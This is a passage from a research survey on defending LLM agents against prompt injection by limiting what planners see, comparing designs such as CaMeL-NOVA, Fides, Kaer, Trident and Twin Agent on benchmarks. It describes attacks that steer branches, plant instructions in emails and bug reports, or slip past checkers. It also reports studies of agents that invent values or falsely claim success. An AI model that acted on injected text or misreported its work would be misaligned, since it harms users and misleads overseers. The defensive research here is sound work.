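The 1.88-fold token use given earlier for CaMeL-NOVA comes from the same 17 tasks and is far below Fides's. It includes five attempts per task, so if the undefended agent had only one, CaMeL-NOVA may have used fewer tokens per attempt than that agent did. The planner accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40 spent on the 17 tasks, mostly because it writes long programs.

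### Newer models on the same kinds of task

Zingrillo and colleagues test more closely how many tasks an agent fails when its planner cannot see, because some of their comparisons use the same model in every role. They ran COBRA, their defence against branch steering, on 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld in which agents can also call tools directly. Each agent had up to five attempts per task.

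| Model in the ordinary agent, also used as COBRA's perception model | Planner in COBRA | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B (2025) | GPT-5 | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| OpenCUA-7B (2025) | GPT-5 | 23.8% | 32.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (2025) | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |

The small models did better with GPT-5's planning, but the two newer models did worse when they had to plan without seeing the screen. Sonnet 5 kept about three quarters of its performance and Kimi K2.5 about three fifths. COBRA also limits which websites the agent can contact, which may have caused some of the loss, but Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of anticipating what the screen will show.

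Foerster and colleagues expect blind planning to become more useful as models get better at reasoning. That is likely, but agents that can see will improve too, so the gap between them and blind planners may not close. In the table, adding a blind GPT-5 planner helped the larger OpenCUA model less than the smaller one.

The loss also varied by program. Sonnet 5 completed 35 of 47 spreadsheet tasks as an ordinary agent and 14 in COBRA, perhaps because the right edit often depends on what is already in the cells. In GIMP, COBRA completed 16 of 26 tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 9.

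To reduce the need for retries, Zingrillo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five plans for each task and merge them into one program with alternative routes. This raised first-attempt successes from 78 to 105 of the 361 tasks when UI-TARS was the perception model. The merged programs cost about $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for the standard method with retries. Succeeding on the first attempt is more useful in practice than a high pass@5, because nobody has to identify which attempt succeeded.

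COBRA reportedly completed 41.9% of the 86 tasks common to both versions of OSWorld, compared with 25.6% for CaMeL-NOVA. But the CaMeL-NOVA figure matches its results after three attempts, while COBRA had five, so the difference would probably be smaller with equal attempts.

CaMeL-NOVA did much worse on a benchmark that its designers had not used. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu et al., 2026) tested CaMeL-NOVA's design on 400 tasks from WebArena, which include work on a forum, a shop and the coding site GitLab. It ran each task five times with each of three models from 2026 (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The average success rate per run was 13.17%, compared with 55.12% for ordinary agents.

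Part of that gap arises because GPT-5 planned every CaMeL run and the newer models only answered its questions about the screen, whereas they controlled the ordinary agents completely. The researchers who reported the result were also presenting a competing system. Still, Foerster and colleagues developed their planning method by studying successful plans on OSWorld, and prompts refined on one benchmark may not transfer well to another.

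Choudhary and colleagues' own system averaged 53.55%. Its planner sees each page with the untrusted parts masked and writes a new short program for every step. This suggests that the blind planner failed more often because it didn't know the page's layout and current state than because it couldn't read the untrusted content. But the system also used the newer models as planners, so seeing the page does not explain all of the improvement.

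On WebArena, the CaMeL design used about 182,000 tokens per task, roughly half as many as the ordinary agent, because it doesn't resend a growing history to the planner. But it took nearly three times as long, at 408 seconds per task.

### When the data contains the steps

Better prompts and more branches cannot fully solve a task such as "do what the email asks". Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks only appear to be like this, and that training a planner on similar tasks would help it predict what they require. This seems right for finding a page on an unfamiliar website, where the user has stated the goal and only the route is unknown, but in the email task the goal itself is unknown.

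A planner could prepare for a few likely requests. Its plan could add any proposed meeting to the calendar, pay any invoice from an approved supplier, and show the user any other email. This would handle some ordinary emails safely, but the sender would choose which prepared action to trigger, as in branch steering.

The planner can also ask the user before the run. COBRA does this when a task depends on an important value that neither the user nor a trusted source has provided. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 11 such tasks, with GPT-5 as the planner and one attempt per task. When a simulated user supplied the value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks in the runs without an attack. When the user instead told it to use the value in the existing record, it stopped safely every time and completed none.

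## Which errors go unnoticed when results never reach the planner?

When an agent stops because a value is missing, the user at least knows that the task is unfinished. Other errors let the run continue. A blind planner has finished its work before they occur, so another component has to detect them, and the plan must already include any response.

### Four kinds of error

The table applies four kinds of run-time error to the request to pay today's invoice.

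| Error | Example | What could notice it | What a blind planner can write in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A step fails openly** | The bank's payment tool returns an error | The interpreter | A retry, a fallback or an instruction to stop |
| **A step fails but is reported as done** | The tool returns "ok", but no money moves | A later look at the account | A step that reads the list of payments afterwards |
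| **A step succeeds on the wrong object** | The money goes to a supplier with a similar name | A gate with a trusted record of the right supplier, or the user | A requirement that the payee match that record |
| **The world changes after planning** | A colleague pays the bill first | A fresh reading just before the payment | That reading, placed immediately before the payment |

A blind planner can prepare for all four only if it anticipates them. Designs such as *Kaer* send the planner failure reports so that it can replan, but these reports open a new channel from the environment to the planner.

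The harm in hiding results from the planner depends on how many of these errors it would catch if it saw the results. Experiments suggest that it would miss many.

### Failures that look like successes

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool's reply had the status "error", the model always reported the failure honestly. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of its answers were dishonest, meaning that it made up a value, repeated the unusable one as the answer or gave a false reason for not answering. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked cut dishonest answers across all types of failure from 14.10% to 0.87%.

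This should also apply to perception models, which likewise turn a tool's output into an answer. In the invoice program, the perception model can report whether it found an invoice, but the format has no option for an invoice it found but couldn't read. Adding one would take little work.

Incomplete data is harder to catch than an explicit error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 2,100 runs by four agents, including ones running on DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When a tool denied permission, the agents reported failure honestly in 78.1% of runs and made up an answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned plausible but truncated data, they gave a false answer in 38.3%. One agent summed half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

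Those agents could see the data. Removing their step-by-step reasoning raised false answers from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults, so reasoning about results helps somewhat. An interpreter does no such reasoning, so it would add up half a table as if it were the whole table unless the planner had written a check on the number of rows.

Ordinary software can run some checks better than a model that sees everything. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied online research databases that ignore part of a query and return a normal-looking answer. They found such faults in 11 of 15 public services. Their main check relies on an identity that any correct count must satisfy:

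N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 100 human samples, 30 of them blood samples. If the service ignores the blood filter, the queries for all human samples, blood samples and non-blood samples each return 100. The last two counts should add up to the first, but they add up to 200.

With no check, seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a fault. Warning the models that a result had failed the check reduced this to 70.1%, while having the software withhold the result reduced it to 1.7%. The software rarely recovered the right number, so the improvement came from declining to answer. A planner that never sees results loses little for this kind of fault, because seeing the warning hardly helped and an interpreter can withhold a result without involving the planner.

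Agents also report actions they never completed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined customer-service runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In airline and retail tasks, the agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. In telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the outcome independently, the figure was 3%. The lower figure fits the idea that independent checks prevent false claims, but it comes from one type of task and 15 cases.

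On another benchmark, Advani found that agents of two designs, one of which planned before executing, recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. A single-shot program can easily do the same. If its last line prints a message that the invoice is paid, the user will see that message even if the payment failed, unless an earlier check stops or redirects the program.

### Wrong objects and changed circumstances

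*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues) distinguishes failures that a retry can fix from actions that succeed but violate the plan, such as a booking that conflicts with the rest of a trip. Their travel system audits each booking and makes a new plan when it finds a conflict. Under a single-shot plan, the same audit could only stop the run or trigger a branch that the planner had prepared. The booking would already exist by then, so the plan would also need a way to cancel it.

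The mistake can also be in the plan. If a program takes the account number for a payment from the wrong variable, every step still works and passes its own check. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose a design in which the planner never reads execution output and a separate verifier inspects how the intermediate results fit together. Their pilot omitted the verifier, and adding a planner made the results worse. The pilot used only five questions and a small model, so this result is only a hint that checking individual steps is not enough.

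*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for acting when the world changes, and the rule suits untrusted planners. The robot takes reversible actions based on the planner's assumptions, but takes an irreversible action only after measurements have confirmed every condition the action depends on. Each measurement can verify an action's effect, refute it or leave it undecided. In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate observations, the rule never allowed a hazardous action, whereas a rule that acted on assumptions allowed one in 7% of trials.

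The executor can apply this rule without telling the planner anything. It could search for the invoice based on a guess, but confirm that the invoice is still unpaid just before sending money. Another payment could still go through between the check and the transfer, unless the bank rejects duplicates.

### Planning without observations

Planning researchers have exact terms for what a plan can achieve when some facts are unknown. In conformant planning, as *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) defines it, a sequence of actions must reach the goal from every possible initial state and for every uncertain effect, with no observations along the way. If *S* is the set of possible initial states and all effects are certain, a plan π is conformant when:

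for every *s* in *S*, carrying out π from *s* reaches the goal

Some simple problems have no plan that works without feedback. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is either closed or locked, and that flipping the lock switches between the two. Flipping the lock would unlock a locked window, and doing nothing would leave a closed one unlocked. No fixed sequence of actions works in both cases, but the robot can solve the problem by checking the window first and flipping the lock only if the window is unlocked.

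A plan with such checks is a contingent plan. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes it as a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each possible observation. The invoice program is contingent because it checks whether an invoice exists and whether the balance covers it. The planner never sees the results of these checks, but they still determine which branch runs.

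The planner gets no report of which branch ran. This is harmless if the branches cover every case and each one reaches the goal, but if the planner left out a case, the error can go unnoticed. For example, if the mail server returns only half the inbox, the program may take the "no invoice" branch without reporting to the planner that it needed a third branch for incomplete results.

A plan with *k* independent yes-or-no unknowns, such as whether each step worked, has up to 2^k cases, so a 20-step plan has up to 1,048,576 patterns of success and failure. The planner doesn't have to list them all if branches rejoin, as in CaMeL-NOVA's plans, but this works only if the program can repair each failure without knowing exactly what happened. If the bank's reply to a payment never arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through, and a plan that treats the missing reply as an ordinary failure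 could pay twice.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the software catches 80% of failures and retries each of those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the whole task with probability:

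0.988^20 ≈ 0.79

The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. Changing the other assumptions shows what matters most.

| Failures caught | What happens next | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 36% |
| 80% | One retry | 79% |
| 80% | Up to two retries, with the same checking | 81% |
| 100% | One retry | 95% |
| 80% | One retry, but half the caught failures are permanent | 53% |

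Catching the remaining failures helps far more than allowing a second retry. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, where survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and recovers from errors. The last row matters because many faults persist however often the agent retries. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, this was true of six of the nine fault types, so the agent needed another source of data or had to report failure.

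An agent's chances of success on successive steps are often not independent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of individual segments, which would predict about 35% success on series of 20 if segments were independent, but it completed 72.7% of those series. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every earlier segment, and part because the model tended to do well or badly on a whole series. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* also finds that agents' risk of failure falls as a task proceeds, whereas Ord, its author, had earlier assumed a constant rate.

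These results come from agents that could see tool outputs, so they probably include some errors that the agents noticed and corrected. A blind plan can correct only the errors it was written to handle. Its failures are also likely to be linked, since one wrong guess about a tool's output format could break every step that uses the tool. The 36% and 79% are useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting how often a particular blind planner will succeed.

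### Acting on old observations

The most direct test of acting without fresh observations comes from robotics. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a controller that plans using a model of how a robot's actions will change what its camera sees. The researchers withheld new images from a simulated robot arm for up to 25 control steps, while the controller kept planning from its own predictions. On close variants of tasks from training, success stayed above 90% for up to ten steps without an image, but the controller failed at 25 steps.

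Ten control steps are not comparable to ten tool calls, because each step consists of two small arm movements, whereas one call can search an entire inbox. The controller also started with an image, which a blind LLM planner never gets. But it received no new observations during the gap, while a single-shot plan can check the environment at every step. The numbers therefore don't show how long an LLM's plan can be.

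Another result from the study may apply better to blind plans. When the controller looked only five steps ahead towards a distant goal, seeing the outcome of each step raised success from 23% to 30%. With nearby intermediate targets taken from an expert's demonstration, success reached 76%. Feedback was of limited use without a nearby target to compare it with. Checks in a blind plan may likewise work better if the planner specifies what each stage should produce.

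### Plans that agents don't carry out

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents follow the plans they write. Each plan was part of the prompt for an ordinary agent loop. The paper reports that only 22% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks carried out the declared steps in order, though its detailed results include a figure of 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, the models followed 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps and almost none with more than seven.

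The rates are approximate because the program that matched steps to actions agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other.

An interpreter removes this problem because it runs the steps as written. The problem returns if a blind planner sends instructions to an executor that is itself an LLM agent, because the executor may skip a step and the planner could not detect it.

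A plan can be bad even if the agent follows it exactly. Oota and colleagues also compared fixed plans with plans that the model revised after each step. On household tasks, revision raised the success rates of all three models, with DeepSeek-V4's rising from 55.6% to 63.3%. On software tasks, revision helped DeepSeek-V4 slightly, but the other two models did better with fixed plans. The experiment varied whether the model could revise its plan and did not isolate the effect of what the planner could see, so it gives only a rough idea of how much hiding results from the planner hurts performance.

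A judge's rating of a household plan also predicted poorly whether the plan would succeed, with a correlation of at most 0.18. Inspecting a plan before it runs can reveal a forbidden payment but may not show that the plan will fail.

Agents also stop early. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (August 2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues analysed 147 recorded benchmark runs that involved no attack. In 56 of them (38.1%), the agent stopped before completing its plan. After its first search failed, one agent skipped the other five steps and concluded that the compound in question was "diamond". Some of the runs used a single agent, so coordination between agents cannot explain all of these failures.

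A program run by an interpreter can end early only at an exit the planner wrote or when an error stops it. But an LLM executor can stop partway through its work and report that it has finished. The plan should therefore check for the result, such as a payment in the bank's records, instead of relying on the executor's report.

### Checkers that read hostile content

CaMeL-NOVA checks the screen against the planner's expectations. This catches accidental errors, but whoever controls the page can influence the description that the check relies on. For example, a page can display "Payment complete" when no payment has happened, and a checker that relies on the page will accept it.

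The 80% detection rate in the calculation applies to accidental errors. An attacker can choose which step to corrupt and supply the evidence the checker reads, so the detection rate for that step could fall close to zero. Retries don't help if the checker never reports a failure.

Even without an attacker, models are easily misled by confident wording. Advani asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to tell false claims of success from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. But in a preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20% to 25% of verdicts from both models and classifiers.

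Bappy and colleagues also attacked a ten-agent system that included a reviewer, a critic and a validator. When the attack came through retrieved content, the system recovered in fewer than 10% of cases with each of the three models tested. The later agents read what the earlier ones had passed on, so the attacker's text reached the components that were supposed to catch it.

The guarantee from Huang and colleagues has the same limit, because it holds only if the measurements are accurate. The counting check by Dip and colleagues also has this limit, because it cannot detect a fault that keeps the identity true. For example, a hostile service could pass the check by inventing three numbers that add up correctly.

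It is much harder for an attacker to get a false result past a check if the evidence comes from a source the attacker cannot write to. The bank's own records can show that $400 left the account and which account received it, regardless of what is written in the email or web page, though not whether the invoice was genuine.

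## How much can a planner be told before it is exposed again?

A planner that learns a payment has failed could choose another way to pay, whereas a blind planner depends on having prepared a branch that fits. But if a stranger can affect a report that reaches the planner, the stranger can affect what the planner does next. Several designs let the planner see some but not all of what happens, passing along anything from a single yes or no to a whole email. They also differ in what the planner may do after receiving it. All of these designs can be compared by how many different courses of action a stranger's text could make the planner take.

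### Counting the attacker's choices

Suppose the planner's trusted inputs and randomness stay the same from run to run. Its next step then depends only on the untrusted messages it has received. A message with *n* possible values carries log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight suppliers carries three. If at most *b* bits reach the planner during a task, then:

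courses of action an attacker can choose among ≤ 2^*b*

A run can be modelled as a tree that splits at every untrusted message. A message with *n* possible values creates *n* branches and leaves *b* − log₂ *n* of the *b* bits for each branch. If each branch has at most 2^(*b* − log₂ *n*) endings, all *n* together have at most *n* × 2^(*b* − log₂ *n*) = 2^*b*. Repeating this step from the ends of the tree back to its start shows that the whole run has at most 2^*b* endings. With *b* = 0 there is only one ending, as with the blind planner.

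*Trident* (November 2026) proves this bound for a complete agent, with the proof checked in Lean. The count has to include every signal an attacker can affect, such as whether a step failed or how many emails a search returned. The proof assumes that the planner cannot observe how long each reply takes.

The bound limits how many courses of action an attacker can choose between, but not how much harm each can do. Suppose the invoice agent's executors accept any payment, and the planner asks whether the supplier has changed its bank account. The planner orders a payment to the account on file if the perception model answers no, or to the account in the email, which it holds only as a variable, if the answer is yes. That answer is one bit, so the criminal who wrote the email can choose between two courses of action, one of which pays the criminal.

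By contrast, a planner that files each email in one of 1,024 folders receives ten bits per email, but the worst it can do is misfile one. A limit on bits therefore needs to be paired with a gate on the planner's actions. If the gate refuses payments to accounts outside the company's records, the most the criminal can do with that one bit is cause a bill to go unpaid.

On this measure, giving the planner an answer is no worse than running a single-shot plan that branches on that answer, since both allow the same two courses of action. But a planner that waits for the answer writes only one of them, after an outsider has influenced which one, so a checker cannot review both in advance.

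### Reading a result at the cost of acting on it

Fides, a design from Microsoft, calls its planner again after every step and stores untrusted results in variables. The planner normally receives only the names of these variables, but unlike CaMeL's planner, it may open one and read all of it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the software then treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and requires the user's approval for a payment or any other consequential action. An attacker's text can influence the planner without limit, but only once this approval requirement is in force.

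Foerster and colleagues had to relax Fides before it could operate a computer. Its planner could not read even the yes-or-no results of checks on the screen, and without a prewritten program it had no other way to branch on them, so they let it read those results. A planner could in principle recover everything on the screen by asking enough yes-or-no questions, so they limited each run to 15 actions, such as clicks, and 70 function calls in total. They also limited how often the planner could reuse a variable. These caps limit the screen's influence on the planner only very loosely, because 70 yes-or-no answers still allow about 10^21 courses of action.

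On 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved as an ordinary agent, the relaxed version solved 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five. CaMeL-NOVA, whose planner received no answers, solved 41.7% on the first attempt and 65.0% within five. Giving the planner answers brought no clear gain, perhaps because a single-shot plan already uses the same answers in its branches. It also raised the cost, because the software resends the whole history to the planner at every step. On the 17-task comparison, Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost about 14 times as much as CaMeL-NOVA.

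Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve Fides by giving the planner more information, none of it from untrusted sources. A planner that hasn't been told the security rules may open a variable too early and then need approval for every later action. Their version, Prudentia, gives the planner the rules for each tool and the labels on its own context. Before opening a variable, the planner has to write down why it needs the contents and which calls it will make afterwards. Because the rules come from a trusted source, they don't use any of the *b* bits.

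Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each needing a consequential action. If the planner reads it without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, but if the user endorses it, the planner may read it and do all ten jobs without asking again.

Endorsing an email is convenient, but it lets the planner see the full email again. If a user endorses an invoice with hidden instructions, like those Sublime Security observed, the planner receives those instructions and can act on them. Approving ten calls is tedious, but the user at least sees what is about to happen each time.

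On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides when neither could ask for approval, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a web benchmark whose tasks do not depend on untrusted data. The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them. They compared Prudentia with Fides and with agents that see everything, but not with a fully isolated planner.

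They also make a fair criticism of earlier comparisons, which usually test a secure agent that never asks the user against an undefended agent that doesn't need approval to act. Many real products require approval before any consequential action, so some of the utility that isolation appears to lose is due to a difference in supervision.

### Failure reports from a fixed list

In *Kaer* (November 2026), the planner receives untrusted information only when a subtask fails. The executor reports one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found", and the planner receives a prewritten description of each. The list has 13 reasons, so each failure would carry at most 13 bits, even if an executor could report any combination of them. The system also limits the number of repairs in a task.

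The planner then repairs the unfinished part of the plan using seven operations, including rerunning a subtask, giving it to another executor and inserting a new one. Ordinary software checks the repaired plan and rejects it if it uses a capability the user has not authorised, or sends one executor's output to another that is not allowed to receive it.

The researchers built a benchmark, Cintra, with 14 tasks that nobody could fully plan in advance. One task requires a revenue figure that appears only on a company's investor page. The executor that reads files was malicious in the 820 attack trials for each system and model. The table gives the attack success rate, then utility without an attack. Magentic-One is an undefended system whose orchestrator reads every reply. ControlValve adds rules, fixed before the run, on which agents may act and what instructions they may receive.

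| System | GPT-5.6-sol (2026) | GPT-5.6-terra (2026) | DeepSeek-v4-pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 65.0%, 91.4% | 52.2%, 78.6% | 49.9%, 84.3% |
| ControlValve | 30.2%, 54.3% | 19.6%, 34.3% | 21.3%, 54.3% |
| *Kaer* with failure reports in free text | 24.3%, 74.3% | 23.7%, 60.0% | 27.7%, 51.4% |
| *Kaer* | 7.7%, 64.3% | 12.0%, 65.7% | 20.1%, 41.4% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the form of the failure reports. With GPT-5.6-sol, the fixed list cut successful attacks from 199 to 63. It also lowered utility by ten percentage points, but that is a difference of seven runs out of 70. With GPT-5.6-terra, utility was slightly higher with the fixed list. None of the systems had a fully isolated planner, so the test does not show how much the failure reports add to a blind planner's utility.

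The fixed list often omits the detail a repair needs. An executor can report that it did not find the information, but it cannot name the place where the information turned out to be. With both GPT-5.6 models, the system regularly solved the same eight tasks and rarely solved the other six.

Most of the remaining attacks avoided the planner. The malicious executor reported success and put instructions in its output, which the software then delivered to the next executor. In other attacks, the executor lied using one of the few messages it was permitted to send, which reported that it lacked a capability. This could get the planner to move the executor's work to the agent that the attacker wanted, and it succeeded in 23% of trials with GPT-5.6-sol.

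An executor could also do nothing and report that it had finished. This worked against the protected planner in 34% of trials with GPT-5.6-sol, but never against Magentic-One, whose exposed orchestrator read the reply and found the work missing. The researchers later added a model to check the outputs of executors that reported success. When the attacker always reported success, this raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT-5.6 models, but the checking model has to read hostile text.

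### A budget for answers

*Trident* gives its planner two budgets, measured in bits. One pays for answers about untrusted content and the other for reports that a step succeeded or failed. Before a question goes to the perception model, the planner must choose a format with a fixed set of answers, and the software charges for it:

| Question | Possible answers | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email contain an invoice? | 2 | 1 |
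| Which of three vendors sent it? | 3 | 1.58 |
| Which of six past payments went to this supplier, if any? | 7 | 2.81 |
| What is the amount? | Unlimited | 0, because the planner gets only a variable |

The software deducts the same amount from the budget whatever the answer is. If the budget is too small, it withholds the answer. It also rejects a format that would let the planner read an account number.

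In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline, using its usual account. An attacker had added a note to one offer with a new account number. The planner asked whether each offer could meet the deadline, then asked which past payment had gone to the chosen supplier. It took the account number from that payment and never received the note. The run used 14.8 bits in all. Budgets of exactly that size would have allowed about 28,500 courses of action, but a payment to any account outside the user's payment history would at least have needed the user's approval.

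The researchers tested the design on ReplanInject, their benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, the untrusted content that contains the attack also decides part of the plan. In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate if the user grants every approval request, and the second is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task. The researchers used two models from 2025 because the newest models resist the benchmark's attacks even without a defence.

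| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.1%, 20.2% | 12.9%, 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0%, 9.8% | 0.0%, 8.8% |
| Fides without approvals | 0.1%, 5.1% | 0.0%, 3.3% |
| Fides with approvals | 6.5%, 36.6% | 6.0%, 75.2% |
| *Trident* | 4.1%, 54.2% | 3.4%, 64.4% |

If the user instead rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, the attack success rate falls to zero for both Fides and *Trident*. A real user would be between these extremes. The most successful attack on *Trident*, which presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had requested, succeeded in 10.0% of runs with GPT-4.1 when the user granted every request. A careful user would have seen the wrong account in the request, but people are likely to approve such a request without reading it because they are expecting one.

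CaMeL's low score is unsurprising because the tasks were chosen so that a planner cannot write the steps in advance. CaMeL also ran with rules written for AgentDojo, which stopped nearly half of its GPT-4.1 runs by blocking calls that contained nothing from the attacker. Fides with approvals did better than *Trident* on Sonnet 4.5, but in 90% of those runs its planner read text derived from untrusted content, which left the user as the only safeguard.

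The experiments do not show that the budgets provide much protection. The researchers set them so high that no run reached them, and they credit the results to the rules on tools, the user's reviews and hiding the text. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and another 5 to 10 for success and failure reports. Even 24 bits allow nearly 17 million courses of action. In a replay of the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, the attack success rate fell only from 4.1% to 3.1%, while utility fell from 54.2% to 49.0%.

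Withholding text from the planner may cause few of the agent's failures. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed text it could not see. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the perception model answered wrongly or the planner stopped early. A planner that could read the email might have avoided some of those mistakes, so the count probably understates how many failures come from hiding it. With GPT-4.1, the defended agent also cost about eight times as much per task as the undefended one.

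### Hints in ordinary language

A fixed set of answers suits an invoice better than a bug report, where the useful detail could be almost anything. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets free text through but keeps it short. An exploring agent reads the untrusted content and cannot take privileged actions. It sees everything the privileged agent has done so far, so the hint it sends needs to contain only what the privileged agent lacks for its next step. Software blocks or cuts hints longer than 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark. A language model then checks each hint for planted instructions.

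The table gives the attack success rate, then utility.

| Benchmark and model | No defence | Isolated planner | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs with planted instructions, GPT-5.2 (2025) | 97.0%, 61.2% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 62.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 41.5%, 61.9% | 0.0%, 30.9% (CaMeL) | 0.1%, 62.9% |

The isolated planner in the first row could not succeed, because it could not read the bug report and nobody could describe the bug to it. CaMeL is a fairer comparison, although the researchers cut its permitted retries from ten to three, which they say lowered its utility from about 35%. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed one more of the 97 tasks than the undefended agent. Its utility was lower on the Slack tasks (66.7%, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent) and higher on the other three groups.

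These are excellent results against fixed attacks, but the bound is too loose to provide almost any assurance. A hint of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 that an English keyboard can type, carries up to 657 bits, and the agent can send another at every step. The design relies instead on the empirical assumption that a short text cannot both get past the detector and persuade a recent model to misbehave. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has no formal guarantee.

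The researchers tested the assumption by using another model to search for the most persuasive hints, then planting text in the bug reports telling the exploring agent to copy those hints out. The agent complied every time. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and the privileged agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so they consider the original successes random.

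Random failures still help an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 4.7% chance, someone who files 50 malicious bug reports has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The 55 unsuccessful reruns do not rule out a 4.7% risk, because there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes. In a separate test, longer hints raised both utility and attack success.

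### Comparing the designs

Each result below gives the attack success rate, then utility without an attack. The Fides and *Trident* results come from the same tests, so they are directly comparable.

| Design | What reaches the planner | What checks it | Test | No defence | Isolated planner | The design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kaer* | Reasons for failure from a list of 13 | Software checks the repaired plan | Cintra, GPT-5.6-sol | 65.0%, 91.4% | Not tested | 7.7%, 64.3% |
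| *Trident* | Answers from fixed sets, within a budget | Software checks each answer and action, and the user reviews some actions | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 34.1%, 82.5% | 0.0%, 42.3% (CaMeL) | 0.1%, 68.0% |
| Twin Agent | Hints of up to 200 characters | A length limit and a detector | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5%, 61.9% | 0.0%, 30.9% (CaMeL) | 0.1%, 62.9% |
| Fides without approvals | Any text, after which the planner cannot take consequential actions | Software checks labels | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 34.1%, 82.5% | 0.0%, 42.3% (CaMeL) | 0.1%, 25.8% |
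| Prudentia | Any text, with full powers if the user endorses it | The user, and software that checks labels | AgentDojo, OpenAI reasoning models | Attacks not measured | Not tested | Up to 9% more tasks than Fides without approvals |

Twin Agent loses the least utility, but its security depends on how well particular models resist short messages. The developer has to measure that resistance again whenever the model changes or attackers improve. The limits in *Kaer* and *Trident* do not depend on a model's resistance, and they suit tasks where somebody can list the useful messages in advance. A few fixed answers and a list of approved accounts would cover most of the work of an agent that pays invoices, but no such list is likely to be long enough for an agent that fixes software.

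All this feedback also helps a planner that is itself compromised. After even a one-bit refusal from the gate, such a planner can try a smaller amount or a different payee. Both *Kaer* and the paper by Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planner is trustworthy, so they do not address this. *Trident* treats all its models as untrusted and applies fixed rules to every call, but a hostile planner could still use each refusal to look for a harmful action that the gate allows within those rules.
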